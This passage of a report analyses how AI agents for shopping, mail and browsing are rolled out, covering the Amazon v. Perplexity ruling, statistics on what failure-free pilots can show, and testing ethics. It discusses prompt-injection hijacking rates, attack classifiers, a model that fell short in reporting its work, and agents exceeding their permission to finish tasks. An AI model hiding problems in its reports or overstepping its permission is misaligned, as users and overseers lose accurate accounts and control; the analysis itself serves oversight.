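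OpenAI expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time, instead of approving each one. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa also expects people to approve most agent purchases only at first. A spending limit could replace some of the protection of individual approvals. If an agent with a limit of $100 a month for groceries were hijacked, it could waste no more than that, which would be unpleasant but tolerable for many households. Without a limit, it could spend everything available on the card.

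Chase refuses to let agents log in to accounts, but it has helped build a service in which they pay by card after the customer approves. That fits the security explanation, because the approval identifies the customer and the substitute number protects the card. It also fits the commercial explanation, because buying groceries through Wallet doesn't move savings to a competitor.

Wallet can still fail at the checkout because shops have spent years setting up their fraud systems to stop automated purchases. OpenAI warns that some will decline legitimate ones. It is asking shops to recognise signed requests from agents, so that legitimate agents can identify themselves and not be rejected automatically.

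### Amazon against Perplexity

An online shopping case brought a federal appeals court the question of whether a user's consent is enough for an agent to use an account. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its agents were not allowed in the store. Comet accessed the store anyway, without the identifying label that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

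On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted the ban. The hacking law applies to someone who "accesses" a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the agent as a tool. Comet runs on the user's own machine and fetches pages from Amazon like any other browser. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in.

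The court found Amazon's security evidence unconvincing. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Like the banks, Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. Perplexity said in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising.

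The ruling does not establish a right to bring an agent into any account. It concerned a temporary ban, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this point. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions on other grounds, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A user's consent may therefore mean that an agent's developer isn't hacking, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve the agent. Delta, Yelp and Kohl's have also blocked agents, as Amazon has done with Muse.

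In September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon amended its lawsuit, and the trial judge has since dismissed part of it but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

Banks may have a stronger case against cloud agents than Amazon had against Comet. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, a company that used Facebook members' accounts with their consent. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), the rule from that case is that once a platform has told an outside company to stop, any further access is unauthorised, even if users willingly shared their logins. Smith left that decision in place but treated Amazon's case as different, partly because the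 earlier court had assumed that Power Ventures was accessing Facebook's computers.

Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser run on computers that their developers provide, and those computers contact the bank or shop directly. This could make it easier for a court to find that the developer is the one gaining access, and a bank's demand to stop might then outweigh the customer's consent. If so, the law would favor an agent in the user's own browser, which can reach every account logged in there, over one on a separate machine.

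## What a limited rollout can and cannot show

A bank deciding whether to allow agents, or a user deciding whether to connect an inbox, would want to know how agents have behaved in real accounts. A limited rollout could provide that evidence. But developers also limit access for reasons other than gathering evidence, and even a rollout with no failures rules out much less harm than it seems to.

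### Why developers limit access

Companies usually say they run limited rollouts to learn from real use. When OpenAI released Operator, it said early feedback would play "a vital role in enhancing its accuracy, reliability, and safety", according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. Anthropic hoped to use its Chrome pilot to collect examples of attacks, and to learn how people want to work with Claude in a browser so that it could design better permission controls.

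Anthropic also wanted to limit harm while its defences were weak. It said it had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release, and it advised testers to keep Claude away from sites with financial, legal or medical information. For a similar reason, Meta held Muse back from everyone until September instead of starting with a small public group.

Starting small also gives a developer time to build monitoring. Anthropic planned to use the pilot to improve the classifiers that detect attacks. A developer may also need time to train support staff to help when an agent deletes someone's mail, but this is an inference, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention it.

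The role of regional law is also mostly an inference. Operator reached Australia, Japan, the UK and several other countries in February 2025, but did not reach the EU until 13 March, seven weeks after the US release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025). ChatGPT agent was also unavailable in Europe at first, and dots were then unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK for two months. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list the excluded countries without giving a reason, though European data protection law is the obvious explanation. Engadget's *How to use a ChatGPT Dot when it rolls out to you* reported in October that Business Premium customers could use dots in every region, which would suggest that consumer rules caused the delay. However, Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*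 (2026) describes dots as new to those countries in December on business plans too.

OpenAI has in effect cited limited capacity at least once. According to BGR's *New ChatGPT Agent AI Is Now Available To Plus Users Worldwide*, it meant to give ChatGPT agent to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers together, but made the cheaper plans wait because of "higher-than-expected demand". Tom's Guide offered a similar explanation for dots, suggesting that an agent working around the clock must be expensive to run, but noted that OpenAI hadn't given cost as a reason. OpenAI didn't count dots' work against users' allowances in the first month, which suggests that it could afford to run them for the small group it had chosen.

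The release of Finances, a ChatGPT feature that analyses a user's connected financial accounts, supports the idea that OpenAI was also limiting harm. OpenAI opened Finances to free users in the United States three days after releasing dots to people who pay at least $100 a month. Both involve sensitive accounts, but OpenAI presents Finances as a source of advice, whereas a dot can act. Finances is probably also much cheaper to run, so cost alone could explain the difference in access.

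The reason for limiting a rollout affects who takes part. Anthropic asked for testers whose computers held nothing sensitive. A high price also keeps the group small, but the people who can afford it may have more in their accounts to lose.

### Four rollouts compared

| Product | First users | How access widened | Stated reason for the limit | Figures published afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
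| Operator | US Pro subscribers, January 2025 | More countries in February, Europe in March, Plus in July through ChatGPT agent | To improve it with users' feedback | Test results for ChatGPT agent |
| Claude in Chrome | 1,000 Max subscribers, August 2025 | 10,000 in September, all of Max in November, every paid plan in December | To learn from real use while strengthening defences | Attack tests in November 2025 and August 2026 |
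| Muse | A closed test, at first among Meta's staff | US adults in September 2026, UK adults in November | Security, as the reason for delaying the release | No attack or mistake rates in the launch announcement |
| Dots | Pro and Business Premium subscribers, September 2026 | A small Plus test in November, all of Plus and most of Europe in December | None in the release notes | Test results at launch, no new ones in the December announcement |

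None of the figures in the last column measures how often an agent did harm in a real user's account. Such figures can be produced. Anthropic, for example, has published a rate of serious harmful actions among flagged sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent.

Claude in Chrome was open to all paying users less than four months after its pilot began, though general availability took a year. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome release notes* record the expansion to 10,000 people on 16 September 2025, three weeks into the pilot. On 18 December Anthropic opened the beta to every paid plan "after months of real-world testing", according to VOI's *Anthropic Officially Brings Claude to Chrome to All Paying Users* (2025). The attack success rate in Anthropic's adaptive test was still 1.4% at best, above the 1% that the company itself called a meaningful risk. General availability, eight months later,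 changed the product's label and let Claude approve its own actions.

### Iterative deployment

Developers call this approach iterative deployment. They release a product to some people, find out what goes wrong, improve it, and release it to more. Anthropic said it would expand access gradually "as we develop stronger safety measures and build confidence".

OpenAI now describes three stages for its models. It first trains and tests a model in sealed environments, then lets employees use it for practical work, and finally releases it to outsiders. Early on, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring, because it is less sure how the model will behave. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls such as approvals. Each move to a new stage requires a safety review, which is meant to check whether these protections together are enough for what the model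 can do and what it can reach.

Under this scheme, a small release is a chance to stop as well as to learn. But dots were already in the last stage when they went from $100 subscribers to $20 subscribers, so it isn't clear whether that expansion needed its own review.

Real use includes requests that no tester would think of, such as the one about birthday toys that ended with Muse exposing private photos. It also shows how often agents encounter hostile content, which actions users refuse, and which mistakes they complain about.

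A pilot is especially useful for finding common failures. If an agent mishandles one task in 1,000, a pilot with 240,000 tasks should produce about 240 examples, enough to identify patterns and check whether a fix works. OpenAI said that ChatGPT agent's safeguards expanded on the controls from Operator's preview, so at least some of that work carried over to the larger release.

Rare failures are much harder to find this way, and a short calculation shows how much harder.

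### The rule of three

If an agent fails each task independently with the same probability p, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small.

If a pilot has no failures, p is probably small, but it needn't be zero. Statisticians often report a 95% upper bound, which here is the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time. Setting e⁻ⁿᵖ equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, so

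95% upper bound ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three. Take an invented pilot in which 1,000 users each give an agent 20 tasks a week for 12 weeks:

1,000 × 20 × 12 = 240,000 tasks.

If none of the 240,000 tasks fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/240,000, or one in 80,000. Someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a week would then have at most about a 1.3% chance of a failure in a year, which they might find reassuring.

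Suppose the developer gives the agent to 100 million people, roughly the number who pay for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat. At the same pace, these users would give it 2 billion tasks a week. If it failed once in every 80,000 tasks, it would fail 25,000 times a week. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the pilot's clean record can't rule out 25,000.

The pilot could be made larger or longer, but the size of the next step matters more than the size of the pilot. Suppose a pilot runs for T weeks without a failure, and the developer then multiplies the number of users by k. If users keep the same pace, the clean record is compatible with up to

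3k/T failures a week,

however many users the pilot had. After 12 clean weeks, a tenfold expansion leaves room for 2.5 failures a week, while the jump from 1,000 users to 100 million, a factor of 100,000, leaves room for 25,000. Anthropic's first tenfold expansion came after three weeks, so even a perfect record up to then would have been compatible with ten failures a week afterwards.

This is a good argument for widening access in small steps. Five tenfold steps, each after 12 weeks of evidence, would take an agent from 1,000 users to 100 million in 60 weeks. Some failures would almost certainly occur, but the developer could measure the failure rate directly while relatively few people were exposed.

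### Why a clean record proves even less

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same after the pilot, but attackers have little reason to target a product with 1,000 users. If one task in 10,000 exposes the agent to hostile content, as in the expected-loss example at the start of this report, the pilot's 240,000 tasks would include only about 24 attacks. If none succeeded, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 12%, so an agent that falls for nearly one attack in eight could finish the pilot without a hijacking. Hijackings would then rise as the product became popular and attracted more attacks, even if the agent stayed the same.

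Combining the pilot with laboratory tests gives a better estimate, because the pilot measures how often the agent meets hostile content and the tests measure how often an attack works. In OpenAI's tests, dots resisted all 2,638 attacks that its automated attacker refined one email at a time. If those attempts were independent, the attack success rate would be below about 0.11%. At one attack per 10,000 tasks, that gives at most about one hijacking in 9 million tasks, or roughly 230 a week among the 100 million users. This is about a hundredth of the bound from the clean pilot alone.

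The lower number holds only if real attackers are no better than OpenAI's and hostile content stays as rare as it was in the pilot. It also covers only hijackings, so developers still have to count ordinary mistakes in real use. Even so, a developer probably learns more from a pilot by counting the attacks an agent encounters than by reporting that nothing went wrong.

Users also miss some failures. If they notice one in ten, a pilot with no reported failures is compatible with a true failure rate of one in 8,000 tasks, which would mean 250,000 failures a week among the 100 million users. The agent's own account of its work may not help. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short partly in how it reported its work to users. An agent that leaves problems out of its reports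 will seem safer in any pilot that relies on users' complaints.

Early users, like Anthropic's volunteers, are probably more careful than later users, which makes the agent look safer than it is. But enthusiasts may also give an agent harder jobs than other people would, which can make it look less safe than it is.

The product also often changes during the rollout. If the developer replaces the model eight weeks into the 12-week pilot, only the last 80,000 tasks directly test the new version, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about one in 27,000 tasks. The earlier tasks still provide some evidence about the new version if it does better than the old one on the same tests, but nobody can say exactly how much.

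It is hard even to define a version of dots. Between September and December, OpenAI added to the models that power them and made them ask for permission less often. Samir Ahmed, who leads work on dots, told Engadget that a dot chooses which models to use, and that this works the same way on the Plus and Pro plans. A failure rate for dots would therefore be an average over several models, and it could change whenever the mix of models changed.

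Claude in Chrome's move to automatic approval was a more important change. A year of browsing in which Claude usually asked first can't show how often Anthropic's classifier makes mistakes on the web.

Finally, failures aren't independent when everyone uses the same software. One attack can work on every copy, and if someone finds it the day after a pilot ends, the pilot will have given no warning, however many tasks it included.

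### The ethics of testing on users

A pilot in real accounts exposes people to risks the developer doesn't yet understand, and some of those people pay to take part. Anthropic's announcement of its pilot warned that attacks could delete files, steal data or make financial transactions. Thurrott's *Anthropic Brings Claude to Chrome in Early Preview* called this "a curious way to advertise a new offering".

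The warning is also the best justification for the pilot. Anthropic told volunteers what could go wrong, gave them a failure rate from its tests, and advised them to keep Claude away from sensitive accounts. The volunteers got early access to a product they wanted and could leave at any time. The main alternative to testing on informed volunteers is to release the agent to everyone and learn from people who don't know they are part of a test.

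However, people in a medical trial rarely pay to take part, and an independent committee normally reviews the risks before the trial starts. A subscriber to a $200 plan has no such review and no promise of compensation if an agent leaks a tax return. The subscriber may also be supplying training data. According to the help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI could use content from Plus and Pro accounts to improve its models unless the user opted out, but it did not train on business customers' data by default. A developer could easily make pilots fairer by charging testers nothing, asking before it trains on their data, and paying for losses the agent causes.

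None of that would give the people who write to the testers a choice. If each of 1,000 inboxes holds messages from 300 people, a pilot could expose mail from up to 300,000 people who never agreed to it. Defenders of the pilot can reply that recipients have always been able to show their email to a human assistant, and that a small pilot exposes far fewer people than a full release.

Both replies are correct, but they don't cover what happens after a failure. To find out why an agent forwarded the wrong message, somebody at the company, or another model, may have to examine the mailbox it was working in. The developer could at least keep correspondents' messages out of its training data and delete them once the investigation ends. That would leave the developer with fewer examples to train on, which seems reasonable because the correspondents never volunteered.

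A different problem is that labels such as "research preview" and "beta" can shift blame to the user. If an agent empties an inbox, the developer can point out that it described the product as experimental. The label is honest as long as the product is unfinished, and it may persuade cautious people to wait, but it doesn't protect anyone who ignores it. Anthropic sold access to the Claude in Chrome beta on every paid plan for eight months. When a label stays on a product sold to every subscriber, users learn little from it about when the product will be safe enough, unless the developer also says what has to happen before the label comes off.

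Critics also suspect that companies decide when to widen a rollout based on competition, whatever the evidence. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) noted that dots appeared days after Muse dominated the app charts. When Anthropic announced its pilot, it said its own safety work was "especially urgent" because other companies' browser agents were already emerging.

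The timing of dots is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI announced them at its developer conference and an agent like that takes more than a few days to build. Developers have also accepted costly delays. Meta postponed Muse by five months, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Jain put it, the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Competition may have more influence on where companies set that bar. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and making it persist when a task gets difficult, and said GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting. Users notice straight away when an agent gives up on a refund that a rival's agent would have obtained, but they may never notice that the rival's agent exceeded its permission to get it. Companies competing for those users therefore have a reason to favour persistence, even if every employee cares about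 safety.

### What a developer would have to publish

Outsiders can't judge a decision to widen access from attack tests alone. Here is an invented statement that would give them most of what they need:

> In 12 weeks, 10,000 users gave this version of our agent 2.4 million tasks. We checked 20,000 of those tasks, chosen at random, and found 14 unauthorised actions. Users had reported two of them. The agent encountered 310 known attacks and obeyed none. We will now admit 100,000 users, and we will return to 10,000 if the rate of unauthorised actions doubles.

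The random check matters most. It found 14 unauthorised actions in 20,000 tasks, which would mean about 1,700 among all 2.4 million, though with only 14 cases the true number could be roughly half or twice that. Users reported only two of the 14, so counting complaints would have missed most of them. The developer would also have to describe the 14 actions, since an unwanted edit to a shopping list is less serious than a leaked medical letter.

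Outsiders can use the number of known attacks to estimate how dangerous the agent's surroundings were. That number leaves out attacks nobody detected, so the developer could also plant harmless test attacks in the accounts of testers who agree, and report how many its monitors caught. Naming the version prevents the developer from relying on experience with an older one. Describing the users would also help, because we couldn't infer much about retired people with crowded inboxes from good results with programmers.

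The last sentence of the statement commits the developer to a standard before it knows the result. Without that commitment, a company that wants to expand can usually find a reason to dismiss the latest failures.

Publishing these numbers would have drawbacks. A developer that searched hard for failures would find more of them and might look worse than a careless rival, so the figures would be most useful if every developer had to collect them in the same way. Random checks also involve reading real users' sessions, which requires consent and would be difficult with Meta's planned encrypted version of Muse. Attackers would gain little, because totals don't reveal which attacks work.

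Existing laws don't seem to require anything this specific. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. But it defines those incidents mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a developer normally wouldn't have to report an agent that leaked someone's inbox. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. That could cover some severe failures, but the reports wouldn't show how many tasks went well, and the public may never see them.

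Government testing before release can't fill the gap either, because it ends before any ordinary user has connected an account. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade may be too powerful to launch* describes an arrangement in which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default, saying it keeps useful tools from the people who need them.

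OpenAI's safety reviews can draw on real use, and the company says its Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but all of these are part of OpenAI's own organisation. CBS News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for outside evaluation of AI companies' models, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed the idea. Outside evaluators would need access to records from an agent's rollout, as well as to the model, to judge whether the agent is ready for more users.
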